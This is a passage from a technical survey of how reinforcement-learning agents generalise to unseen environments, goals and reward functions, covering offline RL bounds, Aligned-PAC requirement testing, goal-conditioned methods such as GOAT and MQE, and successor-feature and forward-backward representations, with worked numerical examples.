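The mixing time is the weak point, because the method has to estimate it from data. In an invented example with γ = 0.99, R = 1, 1,000 long episodes, a divergence of 10 and δ = 0.01, a mixing time of 100 gives a margin of 8.7 on a maximum return of 100. Wrongly estimating the mixing time as 1 would give a margin of only 0.9. Zitouni and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the mixing time makes the margin too small, so they use the largest of several estimates.

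Tasdighi and colleagues train an agent for up to 300,000 steps, freeze its policy and run it for 100 more episodes. They use these episodes to fit a network that predicts the policy's discounted return, and they certify an upper limit on the squared error of the predictions. For well-trained agents, the correlation between the certified limits and the actual errors was above 0.9 in almost all of the five simulated environments. Splitting the data into six parts, and using each part to improve the prior for the next, gave certificates about as tight as those from simpler bounds with twice the data. The certificates are useful to engineers who want to know what a policy will do, but they don't show that it performs well. A policy that fell over in the same way every time would have a very predictable return, so its certified error could be very low.

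### Learning from the logs of many environments

Offline reinforcement learning uses only logs of past behaviour, which is attractive if a half-trained robot might damage a building. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn this way and still do well in new environments. They assume that someone has drawn n environments independently from a distribution and collected logs in each. Their main algorithm, PERM (pessimistic empirical risk minimisation), works as follows:

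1. For each environment, estimate from its own logs how well a candidate policy would do there.
2. Lower the estimate wherever the logs contain little relevant experience.
3. Average these pessimistic estimates over the n environments.
4. Choose the policy with the highest average.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected return of the chosen policy in a new environment falls short of the best policy's by at most

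7√(2 ln(6𝒩/δ)/n) + (2/n) Σᵢ Σₕ E[Γᵢₕ].

Here 𝒩 measures the size of the class of candidate policies, and Γᵢₕ is the allowance for uncertainty in environment i at step h, averaged over the states the best policy would visit and the actions it would take. Adding environments shrinks the square-root term, but the double sum shrinks only if the logs cover what the best policy would do. Steier notes that when coverage is infinitely poor, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

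Evaluating every candidate in all n environments takes a lot of computation. A second algorithm, PPPO (pessimistic proximal policy optimisation), instead updates a policy on one environment after another and returns one of the resulting n policies at random. In its bound, which holds with probability at least 2/3, the square-root term becomes 10√(H² ln|A|/n), where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, 50 steps and a maximum return of 50, reducing this term to 5 takes about 14,000 environments.

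Both algorithms need to know which environment each log came from. Without these labels, pooled logs look exactly like data from a single "average" environment, which can be very misleading. Wang and colleagues give an example with two environments and three actions. The logs contain the upper action only from the environment where it earns 1, and the lower action only from the other environment, where it also earns 1. Both actions look perfect in the pooled data, but each averages 0 across the two environments. The best choice is the middle action, which averages 0.5 even though it earned nothing in the logs.

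The comparison is with the best single policy for the whole distribution, and that policy may itself perform poorly, as in the moving-target example from Beukman and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also say they would like to relax the assumption that environments are chosen independently. Real logs may violate this assumption because they tend to come from whichever customers agreed to share them.

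### Sampling requirements instead of environments

All the bounds so far take the cost or reward function as given. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose sampling this function too. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, represents what the designer wants as a large collection of specific requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss function (a score for bad behaviour), a distribution of situations to apply it to, and a maximum acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how much its driving differs from a human's on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in a set of dangerous situations.

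This has two advantages over a single average. Once the car satisfies a requirement, doing better on it cannot make up for failing another. The designer can also give dangerous situations plenty of weight, however rare they are on real roads.

The natural question is whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets others from the same distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure a violation by the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, with losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. Their misalignment gap is the average squared violation over the whole distribution of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. Theorem 1 gives a recipe for estimating the gap to within ε, with failure probability at most δ:

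- draw N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements, rounded up;
- test the system on k = 1/ε new examples of each, rounded up;
- do the same for N random draws from the training requirements, and subtract.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln 80 is about 4.38, so N = 3,506 and k = 10. The test needs 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each, and the same number of examples for the training requirements, for a total of 70,120 examples. Sampling the requirements adds an error of at most 0.025 to each of the two averages, and judging each requirement on only 10 examples adds at most another 0.025. Their combined error is therefore at most 0.1.

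An error of 0.1 is larger than it seems because violations are squared. A system that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would have an average squared violation of only 0.09. As with the generalisation gap, a small value also means little by itself.

Deciding only whether to pass or reject a system takes far less testing. Theorem 4 implies that 60 fresh requirements with 35 examples each (2,100 examples in total) are enough to ensure that a system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 10% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing all 60.

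As with any such test, these results apply to a system fixed in advance and do not explain how to train one that will pass. The method in Theorem 5 partly addresses this. It repeatedly trains models, giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models violated, and combines them at random. If some single model meets every requirement with room to spare, and each round of training succeeds, the combination meets all the *training* requirements. With 100 requirements and an improvement of 0.1 per round, the theorem guarantees this after about 24,000 rounds, which would be impractical for a large model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on the training requirements carries over to unseen ones.

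They also leave open how to choose requirements that express the designer's intention, which seems to me the more serious gap for goal misgeneralisation.

 

In the lamp example, a requirement that the robot go to the named room when another room is lit would expose the problem. If such requirements make up 1% of the distribution, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 299 has a 95% chance. If nobody has thought to include them in the distribution, no sample will contain one, however many near-duplicates of other requirements it has. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and look for missing ones by studying how candidate models fail. They note that this system might share blind spots with the one being trained.

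## Agents that are told a goal and must reach unseen ones

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a policy that takes the goal as an input, as the cleaning robot's policy must if the robot is to reach a ninth room. A single network, π(a | s, g), gives the probability of each action a in state s for every goal g that the input format can express. A second network often estimates V(s, g), the return the agent can expect from state s when its goal is g. Schaul and colleagues named these value networks universal value function approximators in 2015. The goal is usually a state to reach, which covers far fewer tasks than arbitrary reward functions can.

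The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes the usual argument that a policy trained to reach any specified state is likely to do better on unseen goals, because it learns a flexible mapping from states and goals to actions. But the network will output an action for any goal, and there is no guarantee that the action will be sensible if the goal is unlike those in training.

### Turning every reached state into a goal

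The reward is typically 1 when the agent is close enough to its goal and 0 otherwise, so a half-trained robot almost never earns anything. Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes use of the failures:

1. Someone sends the robot to room five, and it ends up in room three.
2. The training program picks a state that the robot reached later in the drive, such as its arrival in room three, and records that as the goal.
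3. It recomputes the rewards, so that the arrival now earns 1.
4. The agent trains on the altered record, which shows a successful drive to room three.

A drive of 50 steps contains 1,275 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair is an example of getting from the first to the second. But the method needs a rule for deciding which goal a state satisfies, which is easy for positions on a map and harder for an instruction such as "make the room presentable".

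Relabelling can also distinguish some proxy goals from the intended one. Suppose the robot strays into room three while the lamp is on in room five. The relabelled record names room three as the goal, although it was dark, so a policy that follows the lamp would fit the record badly. This requires logs with such detours, because if every recorded drive heads for the lamp, following the lamp still predicts every action, whichever states are relabelled as goals.

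### Training on half a circle

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, studied agents that learn only from logged data. In their simplest test, a point moves on a plane by at most one unit per step in each dimension. The logged trajectories and goals lie mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the test goals lie on full circles of radius 10 and 20. The best policy is to move towards the goal, so an agent that learned this rule would reach every goal.

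The table gives average success over five runs, first on the circle of radius 10 and then on the circle of radius 20.

| Method | 10 clean trajectories | 10 noisy trajectories | 50 noisy trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the logged actions | 67% / 45% | 29% / 6% | 57% / 10% |
| Copying, with relabelling | 72% / 3% | 66% / 12% | 98% / 33% |
| Weighted copying, with relabelling (WGCSL) | 82% / 40% | 94% / 53% | 96% / 81% |
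| Value learning, with relabelling | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 60% / 16% |
| Pessimistic value learning, with relabelling | 39% / 1% | 52% / 16% | 84% / 75% |
| GOAT | 86% / 48% | 94% / 69% | 100% / 92% |

An agent can score near 50% on the smaller circle without extrapolating, because half of that circle is familiar, so the larger circle is a better test. Plain copying did fairly well there when the demonstrations were clean, but when they were noisy it learned the noise too. Ordinary value learning overestimated the value of actions missing from the logs and produced odd trajectories. Pessimistic value learning corrects for this by lowering its estimates for unfamiliar actions, but when the data were few and clean, this also kept the agent in the upper half of the plane. With such data, adjusting the degree of pessimism never raised its score on the larger circle above 9%.

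WGCSL copies the logged actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage, meaning that they lead to a higher return than expected under the policy. It performed consistently well, as did GOAT, which Yang and colleagues built on it. The difference between 40% and 48% after clean demonstrations is well within the variation between runs.

### What the theorem bounds

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for unseen goals. It compares the learned policy π with an expert policy, and it assumes that the expert's way of choosing actions stays the same from training to testing and works well in both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average return of π on the test goals falls short of the expert's by at most

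2R_max/(1 − γ)² × [ε₁ + ε₂ + d₁ + √((ln 2|Π| + ln(1/δ))/2m)].

R_max is the largest reward for one step. The terms in brackets are as follows:

- ε₁ is the imitation error on the training data. It measures how far π's action probabilities differ from those of a stand-in for the expert, on a scale from 0 to 1. The stand-in is the logged behaviour, reweighted towards its better actions.
- ε₂ measures how far the stand-in differs from the true expert.
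- d₁ is the distribution shift, the total difference in probability between the start–goal pairs in training and those in testing. It is 0 if the two distributions agree and 2 if they don't overlap.
- The square root is the price of having only m training samples to choose among |Π| candidate policies.

In the experiments, the discount factor γ is 0.98 and the largest reward is 1, so the multiplier is 2/0.02², or 5,000. The largest possible return, from earning a reward of 1 at every step forever, is 1/0.02 = 50. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the four terms sum to less than 0.01. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the square root alone takes about 88,000 samples to fall to 0.01. If the test goals never occur in training, the shift term is 2 and the bound allows a shortfall of 10,000, which is 200 times the largest possible return.

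So the theorem gives no guarantee for the unseen goals of interest here. It also can't explain why some agents extrapolated to the larger circle, because it doesn't account for similarity between goals. Under the theorem, a ninth room with map coordinates close to room eight's is as large a shift as a room with an arbitrary new label. The theorem is still useful because it lists errors worth reducing.

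### Uniform coverage and GOAT

The designer usually doesn't know the test goals, so Yang and colleagues ask which training distribution has the smallest d₁ in the worst case. They consider every test distribution whose probability density stays below some limit C. Their second theorem shows that uniform coverage of the start–goal pairs beats any uneven weighting. The worst-case shift is then

2(1 − 1/(C|𝒳|)),

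where |𝒳| is the size of the space of start–goal pairs.

Suppose there are ten kinds of trip, and no kind can make up more than 20% of the test. If five kinds each have 18% of the training data and the other five each have 2%, a test made up only of the rare kinds gives a shift of 1.8. Uniform training data reduce the worst case to 1, but the bound multiplies this by 5,000, so it still guarantees nothing. Reweighting also cannot add goals that never appear in the logs, because it only changes the frequency of existing examples.

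GOAT (Generalizable Offline goAl-condiTioned RL) combines these ideas. It relabels the logs, trains five value networks, and copies each logged action with a weight that has three factors. The first grows with the action's advantage, and the second cuts the weight to a twentieth if the advantage falls below a threshold. The third grows with the disagreement among the five networks, which tends to be greater where data are scarce. This third factor pushes training towards uniform coverage without estimating how common each pair is.

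Yang and colleagues tested GOAT on simulated robot arms and a robot hand. In one group of tasks, the arm in the logs pushed a box only on the right side of a table, and in the test the box, the target or both were on the left. Across nine tasks with familiar kinds of goals, GOAT succeeded 90.3% of the time, WGCSL 88.1% and plain copying 59.5%. Across 17 out-of-distribution tasks, GOAT succeeded 67.9% of the time, WGCSL 62.1% and plain copying 21.7%. Refining how GOAT learns its values raised its score on those 17 tasks to 70.9%.

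The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. The refined version reached unseen positions on the left 99.9% of the time when it only had to move the gripper there, but it slid an object to unseen far targets only 25% of the time. Much of the overall gain came from copying better actions. Adding the advantage weight raised success on unseen goals by 24.3 points. Then adding the disagreement weight, which the uniform-coverage theorem motivates, raised it by another 4.5 points.

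### From near goals to far ones

A goal may also be new only because it is far away. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study whether an agent trained to reach nearby goals can reach distant ones. They call this ability horizon generalisation. For example, an agent may have seen every part of a building but never travelled from a particular start to a particular goal.

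Their argument depends on a property called planning invariance. If the shortest way to the ninth room passes the lift, a planning-invariant policy takes the same action whether its goal is the ninth room or the lift. Such a policy gains nothing from a separate planner that breaks the trip into stages.

One way to get this property is to choose actions that minimise a suitable distance d to the goal. The distance must satisfy the triangle inequality,

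d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g) for every waypoint w,

but it need not be the same in both directions, since a robot may be able to go down a step that it cannot climb. Mathematicians call such a distance a quasimetric. Myers and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind that is optimal for all goals within some distance c is optimal for all goals. The proof works by doubling. A goal at distance 2c has a waypoint within reach of the trips already mastered, and the right action for the waypoint is also right for the goal. Mastery up to 2c then gives mastery up to 4c, and so on.

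The proof makes strong assumptions. The policy must be optimal on every short trip from every starting state, and all useful waypoints must lie within the states covered, so the proof doesn't extend to a ninth room in a wing that the robot has never entered. The proof also uses a distance based on the best possible route. A real agent has to learn this distance, and the triangle inequality alone doesn't ensure that the agent learns it correctly. For example, a network could give exactly the right distance for goals up to 10 steps away and a distance of 10 for everything farther. The inequality would always hold and the robot would reach every near goal, but if the goal were 50 steps away, all directions would look equally good.

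Myers and colleagues expect practical agents to lose some accuracy each time the distance to the goal doubles. They model this with a factor η. If success is certain at some distance, its probability is η at twice that distance, η² at four times and η³ at eight times. The sum of these probabilities over all distances is infinite once η reaches 0.5, but an agent with η = 0.5 still fails seven times in eight on goals eight times as far away. With η = 0.8, it succeeds on about half of those goals.

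An experiment in a small maze used 3,000 random walks of 50 steps, which connected only 14% of all start–goal pairs. An agent that estimated distances from these walks, then repeatedly shortened them wherever a waypoint offered a quicker route, generalised almost perfectly to distant goals. Neural networks did less well. One whose distances had to obey the triangle inequality reached a generalisation score (η) of about 0.8, while networks that used straight-line distance between learned features reached about 0.5. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals up to 10 metres away. Both the training algorithm and the network design affected how well it reached farther goals, and no method generalised perfectly.

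### Longer mazes and real robots

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark for learning from logs how to reach goals. Some of its maze datasets contain only short trips of at most four grid cells, and an agent may have to join up to eight of them to reach a test goal. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adds a "colossal" maze, which is 50% larger in each dimension than OGBench's largest original maze, "giant", and can take 4,000 steps to cross. It also presents MQE, a method that combines a quasimetric network with value updates that span many steps. The table shows success rates after training on short trips only.

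| Simulated body and maze | Best of seven earlier methods | MQE |
|---|---|---|
| Point, giant | 49.7% | 59.2% |
| Four-legged robot, giant | 9.2% | 35.1% |
| Humanoid, giant | 6.3% | 26.5% |
| Four-legged robot, colossal | 0.5% | 27.6% |

This is clear evidence of horizon generalisation, although MQE still fails on most long trips with a complicated body. Zheng and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy is at least as good for every goal as the behaviour that produced the logs. The proof applies to an idealised version with a separate entry for each state, and it assumes that the logs cover every state and action. It guarantees very little for distant goals if the logged behaviour rarely reached them.

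They then trained a real robot arm on logs of single manipulations and showed it a picture of the desired result. It moved one object to its place in 12 of 15 trials, two objects in 10, three in 4 and four in 2. If each placement had an independent 80% chance of success, the arm would be expected to place all four objects in about 41% of trials, or six of 15. The small number of trials leaves a lot of uncertainty, but long sequences seem to be harder than the success rate for one object would predict.

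*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) repeatedly splits each recorded trip in half. It trains the value function on the shortest pieces first, then combines their estimates into estimates for longer pieces. A trip of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds of combining, whereas ordinary updates may have to pass information back through all 1,024 steps, accumulating errors. A second training rule joins pieces from different trips to find shorter routes. On the five hardest long-distance tasks in OGBench, the average score rose from 55 to 64.

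*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports large gains for humanoids in giant mazes. On a task where an arm has to arrange household objects, its method scored 60%, against 51% for the best baseline it lists, but MQE had already scored 77% on that task.

Methods that exploit the triangle inequality can do badly when actions have random results. Park and colleagues tested one such method, QRL, which assumes that results are predictable. Agents that assume this tend to treat a lucky outcome as one they can count on. QRL guided a point through a large ordinary maze 86% of the time, but only 4% of the time through a maze of the same size with teleporters that sometimes lead to a dead end. A method that doesn't assume predictable results succeeded 45% of the time in both mazes.

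Adding distant goals to the training data does not easily solve the problem either. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) found that policies trained by copying became worse at reaching nearby goals as the relabelled goals moved farther away. This is a problem for the doubling argument, which assumes that the policy has already mastered nearby goals. The effect depends on how the goals are chosen, and policies could still perform well when training used distant goals only occasionally. Using unrelated states from the logs as goals made every algorithm tested perform worse.

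The standard OGBench mazes keep the same layout in training and testing. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) adds randomly generated layouts to test new goals and new layouts together. Its method, which first learns general movement skills, transferred to other layouts better than existing methods.

*Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) learns from demonstrations how actions change as the goal changes, and uses these relations to extrapolate to unseen goals. It substantially improved success on such goals in five simulated tasks and two real ones, and it gives some indication of which unseen goals are safer to attempt. But it needs a compact description of the goal, such as a few coordinates, and has not yet been extended to goals given as pictures or in words.

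## How one agent can be prepared for any reward function

A goal-conditioned robot can drive to whichever room someone names, but a single destination can't describe some tasks, such as going to the nearer of two rooms or reaching room five without crossing the wet floor in the corridor. Reward functions can express both tasks, and zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to prepare an agent for any reward function in advance. The agent first learns from experience that contains no information about its later tasks, then has to act well as soon as someone gives it a reward function. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, take this requirement to rule out further training, explicit planning and substantial computation, though they note that nobody has fixed how much computation is substantial.

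An agent can prepare for any reward function because a policy's return depends separately on where the policy goes and how much reward those places give. As long as the environment stays the same, only the rewards change from task to task, so the agent can learn beforehand where different policies go.

### Counting future visits

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, records where a policy goes. For a policy π, the entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ by a robot that starts in s, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. The value of the policy is then

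V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′.

In an invented example with γ = 0.9, a policy takes the robot from the lobby into the corridor and then into room five, where it stays. The discounted visits are 1 for the lobby, 0.9 for the corridor and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 for room five. If room five gives a reward of 1 per step, the policy has a value of 8.1. If each step in the corridor now gives a reward of −2 because the floor is wet, the robot can use the same visits to calculate the new value, 8.1 − 1.8 = 6.3, without driving anywhere.

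However, this evaluates only one fixed policy and does not find a better one. The table also needs an entry for every pair of states, which is infeasible if the states are camera images.

### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, count features instead of states. A feature φ is a measurable aspect of a transition, such as how much dirt the robot removed. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

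r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

The weights w define the task. The successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The expected return from doing so, written Q(s, a), is then simply

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

An ordinary value-learning algorithm can learn ψ, with the features in place of rewards. A new task then requires only new weights.

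Suppose the cleaning robot spends one time step on each of two floors, and on each floor it can either sweep or deliver parcels. Sweeping removes 4 units of dirt on the first floor and 1 on the second. Delivering gets 1 parcel delivered on the first floor and 3 on the second. The robot has stored two policies, a "cleaner" that always sweeps and a "courier" that always delivers. The new reward is 1 per unit of dirt removed and 2 per parcel delivered, so w = (1, 2). With γ = 0.9, the options on the first floor are as follows.

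| First-floor action | Policy followed afterwards | Successor features (dirt, parcels) | Value for w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Cleaner | (4.9, 0) | 4.9 |
| Sweep | Courier | (4, 2.7) | 9.4 |
| Deliver | Cleaner | (0.9, 1) | 2.9 |
| Deliver | Courier | (0, 3.7) | 7.4 |

The cleaner is worth 4.9 under the new reward and the courier 7.4. Generalised policy improvement compares all four rows and takes the action in the best one, so the robot sweeps. On the second floor it compares the options again. Sweeping is now worth 1 and delivering 6, so the robot delivers. Its return is 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, higher than either stored policy's return.

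In general, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of Qᵢ(s, a) across all stored policies i. Barreto and colleagues prove that, from every state, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy if the estimated values are exact, and at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than any of them if the estimates are wrong by up to ε.

The combined policy can still be far from optimal. Suppose a storeroom is two steps from the lobby, and both stored policies would turn back after the first step. Neither would reach it, so a new reward for being there does not change any of the values being compared or make the robot more likely to go there.

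A second theorem limits how bad this can get. If the agent has stored the optimal policies for weights w₁, w₂, …, then on a new task w it falls short of the optimal value by at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max · min ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε),

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector and the minimum picks out the most similar task already solved. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and exact values, a new task at distance 0.1 from a solved one costs at most 2. If the weights have length at most 1, returns lie between −10 and 10, so that is a useful bound. At distance 1 the bound is 20, which covers the entire range.

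In one experiment, a simulated arm trained on four of twelve target positions also improved on the other eight. However, the features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had already built the test tasks into them.

### One network for all weights

Storing a policy for every region of possible weights takes more and more memory as the number of features grows. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) trains a single network instead. It labels each policy with the weights w for which it is optimal, so ψ(s, a, w) gives the successor features of the best policy for w. For a new task, the agent enters the task's weights and takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, w) · w.

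The network has to predict successor features accurately for weights it was not trained on, which is reasonable to expect if small changes in the weights lead to small changes in the successor features. If relying on this seems risky, the agent can also evaluate the policies for weights used in training and apply generalised policy improvement to the whole set.

To train such a network, the training program generates rewards from random weights, and the agent learns to maximise them. The designer hopes that these random tasks are varied enough to cover the later ones, but must still choose or learn the features before knowing what anyone will want. If the features describe only dirt and parcels, no weights can express a preference for quiet corridors.

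### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid choosing features in advance by returning to visits. They train two networks, F and B, that each output a list of d numbers. F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, which is also a list of d numbers and selects a policy π_z. B takes only a state and an action. The aim of training is that

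M_z(s, a, s′, a′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) × ρ(s′, a′).

The left side is the discounted number of visits to the pair (s′, a′) when the agent starts with action a in state s and then follows π_z. The factor ρ(s′, a′) is how often that pair occurs in the training data. Roughly, F describes where the agent will go after (s, a), and B describes the ways of reaching (s′, a′).

When a reward function r arrives, the agent does two things:

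1. It computes the task vector z_r, which is the average of r(s, a) B(s, a) over the training data.
2. In each state, it takes the action a with the highest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.

If the task is to reach a single place, z_r is the output of B for that place. Subtracting a multiple of another place's B vector makes that place forbidden. Adding the vectors of two destinations gives the task of reaching either one. Touati and Ollivier show agents completing such tasks, without training on them, in mazes and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

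If the factorisation is exact, the policy for z_r is optimal. The return of π_z under r is the sum of its visits multiplied by the rewards, which the factorisation turns into F(s, a, z) · z_r. When z = z_r, this becomes F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, the true value of each action under the policy for z_r. By definition, that policy takes the action with the highest value. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own true values is optimal, by a classical result about Markov decision processes.

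This holds for every bounded reward function of states and actions. But exact factorisations are very large. Touati and Ollivier prove that one exists when d is at least the number of states times the number of actions, and Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that no smaller d is enough. An environment with 1,000 states and four actions therefore needs 4,000 dimensions, and one with continuous states needs infinitely many.

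Using fewer dimensions loses some information about the reward. If a reward function is uncorrelated with every component of B, its task vector is zero and the agent behaves as if there were no reward. Touati and Ollivier expect the loss to affect fine spatial detail most. In their discrete maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped next to its goal. But restricted tasks can need far fewer dimensions. For example, 2n dimensions are enough to reach any cell optimally on an n-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around.

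They also bound the loss when the factorisation is inexact. If its average error over the training data is at most ε from every starting state and action, the policy is within

3ε · max|r| / (1 − γ)

of optimal. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, this equals 60ε, while the largest possible return is 20. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, ε must be below 1/60. The discounted visits add up to 20, so the average error must be less than 0.1% of the total.

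Training may not find a good factorisation. F determines the policy, and the policy determines the visits that F has to predict, so the prediction target changes as the networks learn. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard proof of convergence fails for this reason, and they leave open whether training converges. In a test with only three states, the predicted visits were still noticeably wrong after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler version models only the behaviour that produced the data, and its errors fell below one part in a million in the same test. But it makes only one round of improvement on that behaviour, which may not lead to an optimal policy.

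### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues bring the bounds for these methods into a common form. The shortfall from the optimal value is at most

C₁ × inference error + C₂ × reward error + C₃ × approximation error,

where the constants depend on such things as the discount factor and the size of the rewards.

**Inference error** arises when the agent cannot recover the best policy even from perfectly trained components. In generalised policy improvement, it is the distance from the new task to the nearest solved one, and it is zero if the stored set includes a policy that is optimal for the new task. Universal successor features have no inference error because the agent can take the new task's weights directly as input. In forward-backward representations, it comes from having too few dimensions for an exact factorisation.

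**Reward error** is the mismatch between the reward function and the closest weighted sum of features. Both methods based on successor features have this error unless the reward function is exactly such a sum. Forward-backward representations do not assume that form, so they have no separate reward error. Instead, the information lost in a short task vector is part of their inference error.

**Approximation error** is the difference between the trained networks and the ideal ones, and every method has it. Methods that learn values directly, such as goal-conditioned policies, have no inference error from recombining parts. But if they compress reward functions into short codes, two different functions may get the same code, and one set of values cannot be right for both.

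Reward error can make the bound on the loss surprisingly large. For universal successor features, C₂ is 2/(1 − γ), or 40 when γ = 0.95, and it multiplies the largest reward error in any state. Suppose a feature indicates only which block of 16 cells the robot is in, and one cell in the block has a reward of 1 while the others have none. The usual way to choose the weights is least squares, which minimises the average squared error. If the data cover the cells evenly, least squares gives every cell in the block a reward of 1/16. The error in the rewarded cell is then 15/16, so the bound allows a loss of 37.5, although no policy can achieve a return above 20.

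Even when the features are informative, least squares can fit the many ordinary states well and the few valuable ones badly. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) adjust the fitted weights so that high-reward states score above low-reward ones, while staying close to the original fit. This raised average success on a set of maze and manipulation tasks for all five kinds of representation they tried. They prove that the loss in return is at most the largest reward error times the total difference between where the chosen policy and the optimal policy go, so a wrong reward does no harm if the agent still goes where the optimal policy would. The adjustment relies on the observation that similar rankings of states usually lead to similar behaviour, which they don't claim to prove. It also can't help in the block example, since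 no weights can separate two cells with identical features.

### Measuring the errors in Four Rooms

Di Ventura and colleagues measured the three errors in Four Rooms, a grid world with 104 states, four actions and predictable moves, using γ = 0.95. The grid is small enough to compute the optimal policies and their visits exactly, so any remaining error comes from the representation. The features showed which block of cells the agent was in. The blocks ranged from 4 by 4 cells, which gave nine features, down to single cells, which gave 104. The rewards were highest at a goal and decreased with distance from it. The table shows how the errors changed as the number of dimensions d increased.

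| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with policy improvement | Rose, and dominated at large d | Fell to zero | Much smaller than for the other methods |
| Universal successor features | None | Fell to zero | Rose |
| Forward-backward representations | Fell, but was the largest error | None | Rose |

Policy improvement's inference error rose because the space of possible tasks grew while the number of stored policies stayed the same. Its approximation error was small because it fits each stored policy separately, without having to generalise between them. The total error was similar for all three methods, so removing one source of error mostly made another larger.

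In a further test with four training tasks, Di Ventura and colleagues varied how far the new task was from the nearest of them. Greater distance increased inference error for policy improvement and approximation error for the other two methods, because their models fit less well far from the training tasks. The lack of an inference term therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will handle unfamiliar rewards well.

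The experiment used simple hand-designed models instead of neural networks, and all its rewards had the same shape. The errors may be much larger or smaller in a realistic environment, but the trade-off probably carries over because it follows from the structure of the methods.

### The same building, enough data and the right reward

All these results assume that the transitions are the same as in training. Successor features and the F network summarise where the robot goes in one building. If someone locks a door, the predicted visits are wrong, and a new task vector cannot correct them because it describes only the reward.

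The training data must also cover every part of the environment that the agent can reach. Touati and Ollivier point out that their theorem guarantees nothing otherwise. If no recorded drive enters the east wing, ρ is zero there, and the factorisation cannot represent a visit to it. A reward in the east wing also adds nothing to the task vector, which is an average over recorded states. The method does not solve the problem of exploring the building. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that data coverage and the choice of d determine the quality of the representation in practice.

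"Any reward function" also excludes some tasks. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, note that the theorem covers only rewards that add up from step to step. Such a reward can't express an instruction to spend equal time in all eight rooms, because the value of visiting one room depends on how the robot spends the rest of its time. The researchers extend the method by training a family of partly random policies and searching it once the task is given. They prove that the family contains nearly optimal policies for a much wider class of tasks, but not that the search will find them.

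Finally, someone has to supply the right reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) identifies the framework's main assumption as that the reward function is fully known at test time, so the agent does not allow for uncertainty about it. In practice an engineer may supply only a sample of states with their rewards. Suppose the task is to be in room five, and the features include "in room five" and "in a lit room". If every state the engineer scored had the lamp on in room five and no other room lit, the two features always agree in the sample. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) then fit it perfectly, and the least-squares solution with the smallest weights is (½, ½). If the lamp is later moved to room six, the robot values the two rooms equally and goes to the nearer one.

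The reward error is zero in every state the engineer scored, but ½ in room five when it is dark. The bound depends on the larger error, ½, which the engineer cannot calculate from the sample. One correctly scored visit to room five with the lamp off would determine the weights. Because the agent's training data need no rewards, they may well contain such a visit, recorded while the robot was wandering, but the engineer still has to include it among the states to score.

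## How zero-shot agents perform and where they fail

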